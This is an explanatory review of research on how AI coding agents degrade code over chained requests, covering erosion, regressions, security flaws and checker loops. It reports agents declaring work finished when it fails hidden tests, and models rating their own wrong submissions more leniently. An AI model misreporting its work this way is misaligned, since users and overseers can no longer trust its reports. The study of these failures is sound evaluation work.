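In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a tool for managing computing resources over eight checkpoints. Its main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The final version handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, though one shared helper function would have been enough. The agents here kept the existing code and added more to it, whereas Programmer 2 had damaged the navigation app by reducing its many files to one script.

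Programs inevitably become somewhat more complex as they gain features, so Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects on GitHub. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
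| Verbosity added per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The averages for the human projects come from their latest versions. The difference from the agents' averages is large, and only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the agents' average. The growth rates are harder to compare, because a step for an agent is a new set of requirements, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain anything from a spelling correction to years of work. The human projects are also established, maintained software, whereas the agents were writing new programs.

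Verbosity is not always a fault either. The Transformers library from Hugging Face scores 0.45 for verbosity, slightly above the agents' average, because its separate files for each type of model repeat much of the same code.

### Why the strict score falls

A checkpoint passes on the strict measure only if the program passes every hidden test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. The best of the 15 agents, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8 per cent of checkpoints on this measure. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem.

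The strict score would fall over time even if later agents did no damage. Suppose an agent gets all of a checkpoint's new features right 70 per cent of the time, and later sessions neither break nor repair earlier work. A single mistake then makes that checkpoint and every later one fail, so the chance that everything is right falls from 70 per cent at the first checkpoint to 49 per cent at the second, 34 per cent at the third and 17 per cent at the fifth.

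The isolated score avoids this by counting only the tests for the new checkpoint. In the example it would stay at 70 per cent throughout. GPT 5.5 passed 55 of the 196 checkpoints (28.1 per cent) on the isolated measure and 29 on the strict one. At the 26 checkpoints it passed only on the isolated measure, at least one older test failed. Some of those older features may never have worked, and later sessions may have broken others, but the two scores can't show how many of each there were.

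A third score, the core score, counts only tests of behaviour that the new specification explicitly describes. Across the agents, it fell from 64.6 per cent at the first checkpoint to 35.5 per cent at the last. The isolated score fell proportionally more, from roughly 26 per cent to 7 per cent, judging by the ratios between the two scores that Orlanski and colleagues report. Failures on old tests can't explain these declines because neither score includes those tests.

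The inherited code may have become harder to extend, or the later requests may have been harder. Matching code by its structure, for example, is harder than searching for text. Giving an agent the same late request with a sound codebase would help separate these explanations, and *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they extended a reference version of the code than when they built on their own. That suggests inherited code matters a great deal, but the tests in that benchmark are cumulative too, so part of the gap may come from old failures that were never repaired.

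### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes models released since the original tests. The table shows some of the best results, with Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.5 for comparison.

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
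| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score, but it passed only three more checkpoints than GPT 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's code was half as verbose as GPT 5.5's and slightly more eroded. With more effort, Opus 5.5 wrote less eroded code but passed fewer of the 196 checkpoints, four fewer on the core measure and three fewer on the strict one. It also cost about four times as much. The leaderboard has no scores yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2.

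### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts aimed at code quality. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and very large functions. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan the work, write a simple solution and then tidy it up.

Their abstract states that quality guidance reduced initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third, but the body of the paper gives a reduction in initial erosion of up to 62.3 per cent. The published averages over all checkpoints fit the larger effect better:

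| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Verbosity, plain prompt | Verbosity, anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The anti-slop prompt therefore cut erosion by 34 to 57 per cent and verbosity by 27 to 34 per cent. "Up to a third" is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion.

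The code started out cleaner but generally still declined at about the same rate. The one exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1 per cent and lowered the average strict score, by 2.4 points for anti-slop and 3.6 for plan-first. GPT 5.5 lost the most with the anti-slop prompt, passing 18 checkpoints instead of 29. A few unlucky errors could account for much of that drop, because one early mistake can make a whole series of checkpoints fail.

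### Feedback after every change

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) had more success in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* by giving the agent feedback while it worked. Each time the agent changed the code, software measured the complexity of the functions involved and listed any that scored above 6, so the agent could simplify them before continuing. The researchers tested this on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems with four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

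A comparison group received a general reminder about code quality just as often, but no measurements. With the reminder alone, average erosion at the end ranged from 0.05 for Haiku to 0.70 for Luna. When the reminder came with the complexity report, it was below 0.01 for all four models. Erosion never exceeded 0.022 at any checkpoint with the report, so the code's structure did not steadily worsen as it had in the original tests.

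For Haiku, the reminder lowered erosion by 0.38 compared with no message, and the report lowered it by only another 0.05. The reminder's timing may explain why it helped so much. Chapados and colleagues repeated their quality instructions after each change, while Orlanski and colleagues gave theirs once per checkpoint.

Part of the improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones, which by itself lowers the erosion score. To check this, Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that a program used only once back into the code that called them. After this, only 8 to 18 per cent of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. The total number of branches in those models' programs fell by 14 to 21 per cent, so the agents had simplified the code to some extent. Splitting a function can also make it easier to read and test.

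Cleaner structure did not make the programs more correct. In a version of the experiment that also showed the agent which lines its own tests had missed, the share of hidden tests passed fell by 1.7 points on average (95 per cent interval for the change, −3.6 to +0.1). The drop was 4 points when missing results were counted as failures, so the feedback may slightly reduce correctness.

Correctness also had little room to improve, because pass rates on this benchmark are near saturation, according to Chapados and colleagues. They counted the share of tests passed, whereas the strict score requires a program to pass all of them. A program that passes 99 of its 100 tests scores 99 per cent on their measure and zero on the strict one. The low strict scores on the leaderboard can therefore come from programs that mostly work.

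### Does messy code harm the next agent?

In the SlopCodeBench results, a program's erosion had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018). If erosion made code harder for agents to extend, more eroded programs should have had lower pass rates. Erosion's correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for the cost.

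These correlations mix many different problems and agents. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested the question more directly by giving the same agent the same task in clean and messy versions of the same codebase. They used agents to make six such pairs, three by degrading clean code and three by cleaning up messy code. The two versions in each pair had the same external behavior.

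Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times each in both the clean and the messy version of the code, 660 attempts in total. It passed about as many tests in the messy code as in the clean code. In the clean code it used 7 to 8 per cent fewer tokens and returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited.

Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes the software they used to measure cleanliness. The company has an interest in showing that clean code matters, so the lack of any effect on the pass rate is more convincing. But each attempt was a single change to an existing project, so the experiment can't show what happens when agents add one feature after another to code that is already messy. People may also find the same code much harder to maintain than agents do.

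So far, the evidence that agents leave increasingly untidy code is much stronger than the evidence that this untidiness makes the next agent fail. Longer sequences might reveal more harm. BOBA-Bench comes closer to testing this than SlopCodeBench does, because it has twenty requests in a row rather than at most eight checkpoints.

### Asking for improvements to finished work

An agent asked to add a feature has a reason to change the program, but a request such as "make it better" does not identify anything that needs changing.

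Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, had four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) produce an answer to each task and then improve it 11 times. There were 50 tasks in each of three areas: scientific ideas, short data-analysis programs and difficult competition maths. Some runs used vague instructions to improve or refine the work, while others used specific ones, such as to make an idea more practical or a program faster.

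After the first turn, the model's input contained only its latest answer and the instruction to improve it, not the original task. This is a severe handicap, especially for code, because a model without the requirements may remove something that the tests depend on.

When models revised their programs repeatedly, the first version was usually the best. With instructions to make the code faster, Claude initially passed the tests on 90 per cent of tasks. Pass rates for the stronger models then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Vague instructions made Claude's programs grow to more than 40 times their original length. These figures probably overstate the harm from repeated requests in practice, because a coding agent normally has access to the specification throughout.

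Asking for a specific quality did improve it. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked to make code more readable, the code's readability score, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 8.6 to 9.1 out of 10. But when Claude was asked for speed, its code became far more complicated than the tasks required, and the code's suitability score fell from 9.3 to 2.4.

In one task, Claude proposed research on ocean currents and was repeatedly told to make the idea more novel and surprising. The first version used swarms of tiny sensors that follow the currents, the second used engineered plankton, and the third used quantum-entangled organisms. The twelfth described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The judge's score for originality rose from 6 to 9 out of 10 by the third turn and stayed there, while feasibility fell from 5 to 1. When asked for practical ideas instead, Claude received nearly perfect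 scores for clarity and feasibility by the eighth turn.

In maths, accuracy rose over the 12 turns, from 32.4 to 45.2 per cent for Claude and from 6.9 to 40.5 per cent for Llama. The best instruction was to explain each step in more detail, which brought Claude to 76 per cent and Llama to 82 per cent. Asking for a different method usually left accuracy below 20 per cent.

The maths gains are surprising, since most earlier experiments found that unaided revision did little for maths or made it worse. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, also finished ahead of Claude, which is odd on problems this hard. A Gemini model graded all 12 attempts together against the correct solution. It rated the soundness of Llama's reasoning at only 3.7 out of 10 on the last turn, averaged over all the instructions. Someone should check the final answers by another method before relying on these figures.

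A model may find the right answer while revising and then abandon it. In one problem, two numbers were linked if their sum was a square, and Claude had to find the smallest n for which the numbers 1 to n were all connected. The correct answer is 14. Claude answered 15 twice, changed to 14 for four turns, then went back to 15 for the last six.

### Security after repeated improvement

A program can become less secure while still working, and ordinary tests may not detect the change. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) began with ten short C and Java programs for security-sensitive jobs such as storing passwords and checking permissions. Analysis tools and human experts had found no vulnerabilities in them.

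GPT-4o then revised each program ten times, with no human corrections in between. The researchers repeated this with four kinds of instruction, giving 40 sequences and 400 revised programs. They checked each version with analysis tools and by hand, and found 387 distinct vulnerabilities:

| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 |
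| Make it better (no details) | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The early versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each, and the versions from rounds eight to ten averaged 6.2. In one sequence, GPT-4o made a memory-handling function faster by removing the check that kept it within its allotted space. By the seventh round, the model had written its own memory manager, with several places where the program could use memory it had already freed.

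GPT-4o introduced vulnerabilities even when it was told to improve security. It often replaced standard encryption software with its own versions, added unnecessary layers of protection that did not fit together properly, or used outdated methods. However, 27 per cent of rounds with this instruction made the code more secure overall, mostly among the first three.

The abstract also reports a 37.6 per cent increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The body of the paper never gives that figure or the counts needed to check it, so the total of 387 is a better summary of the results.

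That total does not measure the overall effect of revision on security. The starting programs had no known vulnerabilities to fix, so, as with DELEGATE-52, the result could only stay the same or get worse. If the programs had started with flaws, revision might have fixed more than it introduced. The feature requests also made the programs do more, which creates more places for vulnerabilities, and Shukla and colleagues did not test human programmers making the same changes.

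Shukla and colleagues studied only ten starting programs and one model, which is now old. They found that more complex versions tended to have more vulnerabilities, but their main statistical analysis makes this link look more certain than it is, because it treats all 400 versions as separate cases when each was a revision of the one before.

They recommend that a person review the code after at most three rounds. They did not test that limit, and it would not have prevented the first vulnerabilities, which appeared in the earliest rounds. In the memory-handling example, GPT-4o removed the safety check in round one.

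## Twenty requests in a row with nobody checking

When an old feature failed in SlopCodeBench, the scores could not show whether it had ever worked. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) recorded this by testing the whole program after each request. It gave ten models longer sequences of requests than SlopCodeBench did, using BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects.

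The models completed about 95 per cent of requests given on their own but only 51 per cent of the chains. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the drop to mistakes that nobody caught. By their account, agent-written code that has passed its tests is nearly as good to build on as code written by people.

### How a chain is built

Cuadron and Gupta searched each project's history for runs of consecutive commits in which the developers had changed both the program and its tests. They used a run as a request only if the new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it. Each chain has twenty of these requests in a row. The developers changed 73 lines for the median request.

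Language models, mainly versions of Claude Opus, used the new tests, the commit messages and any linked discussion to write a specification for each request, without seeing the developers' solution. Models from three companies then had to agree that each specification gave a competent engineer enough information to pass the tests. Finally, the developers' code had to pass every test at all 20 points in the chain.

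An agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, with the specification and the project as the previous request left it. It can edit and run the code, and submits the work when it considers the request finished. It can read the project's saved history but has no record of earlier conversations. It does not learn whether its work passed or that the request is part of a chain.

After each submission, a separate program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, leaving out any that the developers' later changes made obsolete. Two things can go wrong:

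- A silent miss is a submission that fails the request's own tests, although the agent has reported the work as done.
- A regression shows up as a previously passing test that now fails.

The next request arrives in either case.

A chain from Cleo, a library for building command-line programs, shows how a regression can happen. Request 8 asked for three decorators, labels that a programmer attaches to a function, and each had to turn the function into a command. GPT-5.6 Sol did this correctly. Request 9 asked for decorators that could be combined on one function. Working in a new conversation, the model searched the commit history for behaviour it should preserve, saw that the decorators were only one commit old, and concluded that there was none.

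The new version worked when the decorators were combined, but two of them no longer worked alone. Request 9's test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain. Four other models broke the same two tests. The handover did not include the old specification, which would have made the risk clear.

### Results for ten models

Each model attempted every chain eight times. The table shows six of the ten.

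| Model | Complete at the end | Complete with no failure on the way | Attempts with a regression | Complete in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 60.0% |
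| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 60.0% |

A chain counts as complete if the final program passes every test, so an agent can break something and still succeed by repairing it later. The strict score in the third column allows no failure at any point, and it averages about 39 per cent across all ten models. Agents broke an earlier test in 23 to 43 per cent of attempts, depending on the model.

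Much of the difficulty comes from particular requests. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 44 chains, and all ten completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in each group. When two models both failed on a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance.

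### How small failure rates add up

Let h be the chance that a request causes the first failure in a chain that has had none so far. If h stays the same throughout, the chance of getting through all 20 requests without a failure is:

(1 − h)²⁰

For Claude Opus 5.5, h is about 2.8 per cent. The formula predicts a strict score of 56.8 per cent, and the model scored 55.7 on its first attempts. For GPT-6 Astra, h is about 4.6 per cent. The formula predicts 39.0 per cent, and the model scored 36.1. Across the ten models, h ranges from about 3 to 6 per cent, and the formula is never more than 2.9 points too high.

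The match is close partly because h was estimated from the same chains it is used to predict. It still shows that first failures are spread fairly evenly along the chain, although GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 3.3 per cent in the first five requests to 6.7 per cent in the last five. Earlier failures cannot explain that rise, because the rate covers only chains that had none. Later requests may be harder, and by then there is more working code to break.

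If twenty independent requests each had a 95 per cent chance of success, all twenty would succeed 36 per cent of the time, slightly less often than they did for the models. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) multiplies success rates in this way to set a baseline for tasks whose stages form a single path, because overall success can fall sharply even when length itself causes no extra failures.

An average success rate gives only a rough baseline, though. If half the chains had a success rate of 100 per cent per request and the other half 90 per cent, the average would still be 95 per cent, but 56 per cent of chains would complete all twenty requests without a failure. The BOBA-Bench chains clearly differ in difficulty, so the multiplied average could hide some extra loss.

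The strict score cannot measure the harm of building on a mistake either, because the chain has already failed once the mistake is made. That harm can only affect whether the program is complete at the end, which also depends on repairs. On the first attempts, 27 per cent of the tests that failed later passed again, usually within one or two requests. Because of these repairs, more chains were complete at the end than had gone through without a failure.

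Simple compounding can greatly underestimate success when a benchmark mainly scores the end result. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of calls to online services, GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 per cent of steps in isolation. Compounding predicts about 35 per cent success over 20 steps, but the model achieved 72.7 per cent. APIFlow-Bench scores only the last step and the earlier results that later steps depend on. BOBA-Bench, by contrast, requires every feature to keep working unless the developers themselves replaced it.

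### Who wrote the code, and whether it worked

A request late in a chain builds on code that an agent wrote and that may be faulty. Cuadron and Gupta ran two more experiments to separate the effect of agent authorship from the effect of faults.

In the first, all the earlier code had passed its hidden tests, and was written either by the developers or by the model, which retried each request until it passed. Claude Opus 5.5 then completed 95.9 per cent of next requests on its own code and 96.5 per cent on the developers'. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 94.0 and 93.2 per cent. Across eleven models, completion rates on agent code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on developers' code, and averaged 1 point lower. The gap showed no clear sign of growing, even after 14 requests' worth of agent code. This agrees with the weak link SlopCodeBench found between untidy code and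 failure at the next checkpoint.

The second experiment started from silent misses and gave the model its next request without mentioning them. The table shows how often that request's own tests failed, not counting failures left over from the earlier miss.

| Model | After work that passed | After a silent miss | Same requests on developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
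| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Comparing the first two columns exaggerates the damage, because misses tend to come in difficult parts of a project, where the next request is harder too. The last column corrects for this by comparing results on the same requests. GPT-6 Astra still failed about twice as often after a miss, and Kimi K3 more than four times as often. Fable 5's difference of 9 points could be due to chance.

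The developers' code differs from the agent's in authorship as well as correctness, but the first experiment suggests that authorship explains little of the gap. Conversation length is also an unlikely cause, since starting a new conversation on the same faulty code did not help. It is less clear how a missed request affects later ones. A gap of 14 to 26 points remained even when the next request did not involve the missed request's code. These figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the missing feature is not always the direct cause of later failures.

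A similar pattern appears outside programming. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects that involve many web applications. The agents did substantially worse on subtasks inside a complete project than on the same subtasks in isolation, and none finished a whole project.

### Why the mistakes survive

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97 per cent of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent overall. An agent that misunderstands a request can easily write a test that repeats the mistake.

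Checking only the newest feature would also miss many faults. In 38.5 per cent of first failures, the new feature worked and only older behaviour broke. Most regressions in first failures damaged something that a previous request in the same chain had added or changed, typically about three requests earlier.

BOBA-Bench probably makes regressions more common than they would be in a well-tested project. The hidden tests are never added to the project, and the agents are told not to modify the existing tests. Normally, the tests for Cleo's request 8 would have stayed with the code, and the agent could have run them during request 9.

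Outdated tests can cause a regression. In a project called lkml, request 2 removed a colon from some output, but two old tests still checked for it. When those tests failed during request 4, Fable 5 put the colon back, which broke the behaviour that requests 2 and 3 had specified. The model restored the correct output at request 7.

A second agent checking the first one's work did little better than guessing. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 1,090 pairs of submissions, each pair containing one right and one wrong submission for the same request. Although the reviewers could write and run their own tests, on average they judged only 53 per cent of submissions correctly, when guessing would give 50.

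Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, rejecting 23 per cent of the wrong submissions and 8 per cent of the right ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60 per cent of the wrong ones, but also 58 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 ordinary submissions, about 86 would be wrong. At these rates, Opus 5.5 would catch 20 of them and also reject 71 right ones.

That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the pairs come from requests that at least one model had already failed, and easier work may be simpler to judge. Still, a reviewer is most useful for catching mistakes that the author did not notice. The models also accepted their own wrong submissions more often than those of other models. Opus 5.5 accepted 91 per cent of its own and 75 per cent of other models', which is a reason to have a different model do the reviewing.

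### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta next tested how much a very simple external check would help. If the work failed any hidden test for the requests so far, the agent was told that verification had failed, but not what the fault was, and was given the latest specification. It then had one chance to repair the work, in a fresh conversation, before the next request arrived.

| Model | Complete, no message | Complete, with message | Regression, no message | Regression, with message |
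|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Average of all ten | 51% | 59% | 35% | 41% |

These figures come from one attempt per chain. The gains ranged from 1 to 22 points, and for three models, including GPT-6 Astra, they could be due to chance. The share of chains in which an earlier test broke rose by 3 to 9 points, because each repair could also damage working code. The message did not raise any model's strict score by much, since that score counts a failure even if it is later repaired.

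Perhaps the message could have been more helpful. It said that the latest specification was not satisfied, even when the failing test belonged to an older request. An agent that received it after Cleo's request 9 would have been sent back to a specification it had already met.

Naming the failing tests worked much better than sending the bare message. For Claude Opus 5.5, one round with the names repaired 44.5 per cent of failures, compared with 16.8 per cent for one round of the bare message and only 28.8 per cent for four. Agents given the names also broke previously working tests more often, in 12.0 per cent of cases compared with 7.2 per cent, probably because they changed more code.

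After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had passed the first time. Across five models, the next request failed in 3 to 12 per cent of cases after a successful repair and in 23 to 31 per cent after an unsuccessful one. Some of this difference is a selection effect, because the mistakes agents can repair are likely to be in easier parts of a project.

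Real checkers also raise false alarms. On 100 of the chains, Cuadron and Gupta sometimes told the agent that correct work had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76 chains when the messages were accurate, 71 when one in ten correct submissions drew a false alarm, and 67 when half did. It completed 69 without any messages. False alarms can therefore cancel the benefit of checking, although the smaller differences are uncertain with only 100 chains.

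### CodeThread and the case against agent-written code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about agent-written code in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Their method, CodeThread, turns a programming task into two steps. First, the researchers remove the bodies of some functions from a project, and an agent writes new ones that must pass the existing tests. Then an agent works on a real bug report or feature request twice, once on the agent's version of the code and once on the original human version.

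Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 attempted tasks from four benchmarks. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the model solved fewer tasks on agent code than on human code. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2 to 32.0 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. Combining the published counts for all four models gives success rates of about 53 per cent on human code and 48 per cent on agent code.

The agent code had passed the existing tests, so it was not faulty in the way a silent miss is, but tests do not cover everything a function does. The agents often changed how functions handled bad input or errors, for example by filling in a default value where the human code would have stopped with an error. When they had made such a change, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. Measures of complexity in the agent's first piece of code did not predict the outcome.

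Patel and colleagues had another model examine 262 cases where an attempt failed on agent code but succeeded on human code. The model attributed 54 of the failures, or 21 per cent, to these hidden differences.

That percentage probably understates their importance. Each model had only one try on each version, so luck alone would make some results differ between the two. Only the attempt on human code succeeded in about 292 cases, and only the attempt on agent code succeeded in 162. Luck should produce equal numbers of each, so about 130 of the failures on agent code are in excess of what luck would explain. If the judge was right about the 54, they could account for roughly two-fifths of that excess.

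Unverified faults may therefore explain part of the gap, but much of it remains unexplained. The projects in CodeThread are mostly larger, and the models are older. The tests for the second step were also written for the human version and may depend on details that nobody specified.

Cuadron and Gupta dealt with that last problem by removing 14 chains in which a model failed a hidden test when building on its own code but passed it when building on the developers'. They reasoned that the test depended on details of the human code that were missing from the specification. Removing these chains makes the benchmark fairer to agents but also excludes the kind of case that CodeThread counts against them. BOBA-Bench's average authorship gap of 1 point may therefore be too small, while CodeThread's gap of 5 points may be too large.

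### Fresh conversations and the simple harness

Starting each request in a new conversation may have contributed to the decline in BOBA-Bench, along with the lack of checking. In earlier runs, Cuadron and Gupta kept one conversation going through the whole chain. On a measure close to the strict score, Fable 5 completed 65.7 per cent of chains that way, compared with 36.4 per cent when each request began afresh. The corresponding figures were 52.1 and 36.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and 43.9 and 32.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

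This is not a controlled comparison, because some other settings may have differed between the runs. But the differences are large, and an agent that remembered Cleo's request 8 would have been less likely to undo it. Starting a fresh conversation made little difference after a silent miss, but that experiment counted only failures in the new feature, not regressions, so it does not rule out that memory helps prevent them.

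All the main runs used mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). On 58 of the chains, Cuadron and Gupta also tried four models with three richer harnesses: Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi. None of these harnesses completed more chains than mini-swe-agent. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 of the 58 with mini-swe-agent and 31 to 35 with the others. The richer harnesses also started afresh at every request, so the test does not show what a lasting memory or a file of notes would add.

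### Specifications, project size and real use

Because models wrote the specifications from the hidden tests, some tests may require behaviour that the specifications do not mention. Cuadron and Gupta had one model label 4,787 failures and a second re-examine the doubtful ones. The second model attributed 795, about one in six, to a test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. If the same share of first failures had this cause, removing them would raise the average strict score from 39 to about 46 per cent. No person has checked the labels. Nearly all the doubtful requests were possible, since another model or attempt had passed them.

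Most of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the first chain. In a typical chain of 20 requests, the longest line of dependent requests is only six, counting a request as dependent if it uses something an earlier one introduced.

Larger steps appear to be much harder. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps, each of which would take several hours of engineering work. The best model solved 18.5 per cent of the tasks, and all nine models failed the same 38.

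People who use coding agents often stay involved between requests. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions from working software engineers. A third had at least three messages from the user, and in these the engineers moved between asking questions, planning, reviewing and changing code. In BOBA-Bench, nobody does any of this between requests. In a separate pilot on 700 tasks, splitting a task into several steps roughly doubled the cost without consistently changing the success rate.

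## Revision loops with an external check

In BOBA-Bench, telling an agent that its work had failed a hidden test helped it complete more chains, but if the repair broke something else, the damage stayed in the program. A system can prevent this by testing every change and undoing the ones that fail:

1. The system stores a working version and its test results.
2. An agent proposes a change.
3. Ordinary software tests the changed version.
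4. If the new version passes or scores higher, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the system discards it and goes back to the stored version.

Suppose the shop's basket program has one test for ordinary baskets, one for vouchers and one for empty baskets, and the original program fails only the empty-basket test. The system keeps a change that handles empty baskets, because all three tests then pass, but discards a change that deducts the voucher after tax, because the voucher test fails.

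Rollback protects only what the check measures. If an agent deletes the code that records each sale for the shop's accounts to make the program run faster, all three tests still pass and the system keeps the change.

A system that keeps any version with a higher total score will accept a change that fixes three features and breaks one. Requiring every earlier test to keep passing prevents this, but it also rules out changes that temporarily break something on the way to a better design. With a perfect check, the stricter rule gives a keep rate of 100 per cent, so extra rounds cannot lower accuracy.

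### Logic programs and a solver

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models solve problems by writing logic programs instead of answering directly. They used answer set programming, a language in which a program lists rules and constraints, and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy them all. Rules can have exceptions, as in "birds fly unless they are penguins."

The model writes a program and the solver runs it. The model then reads the solver's output and either accepts the solution or rewrites the program, up to a maximum number of revisions. The solver is an external check, but the model decides whether to revise, and no step restores an earlier version.

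Five models attempted 1,000 problems, including grid puzzles, unusual Sudokus, planning tasks and questions about rules with exceptions. They averaged 54.6 per cent accuracy without revision and 78.0 per cent with it. They averaged 51.3 per cent when they answered directly instead of writing programs.

| Model | Without revision | With revision | Revisions per problem | Accepted answers that were wrong |
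|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 0.5 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 0.9 | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 2.0 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 2.2 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 5.4 | 37.3% |

Across all five models, 634 of the 4,534 accepted answers were wrong, or about one in seven. The solver always detects a syntax error, which stops a program from running, but it can't detect that a program describes the wrong puzzle. On the grid puzzles and Sudokus, revision by the four stronger models cut the number of programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18. But the number that ran and gave a wrong solution rose slightly, from 117 to 127, probably because some of these programs had previously failed to run.

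Much of the improvement therefore came from getting programs to run. Writing a new program might also have removed many of the syntax errors, but Ishay and Lee did not compare revision with an equal number of fresh attempts.

Revision lowered accuracy for three of the five models on a task that asked whether a conclusion holds in at least one possible solution. DeepSeek V3 fell from 71.0 to 55.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.5 to 93.8 per cent. A model that misjudges a correct result can still replace a correct program with a faulty one.

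### When the checker is another model

A solver can't check a proof written in ordinary language. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a model as the checker instead. They tested their pipeline on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that requires full proofs. The same model plays every role, with different prompts:

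1. The solver writes a proof.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. The verifier goes through the proof step by step and lists any problems, separating errors that break the argument from gaps in the explanation.
4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and removes false alarms.
5. The solver corrects the proof, which then goes back to the verifier.
6. The system accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and rejects it if serious problems keep appearing.

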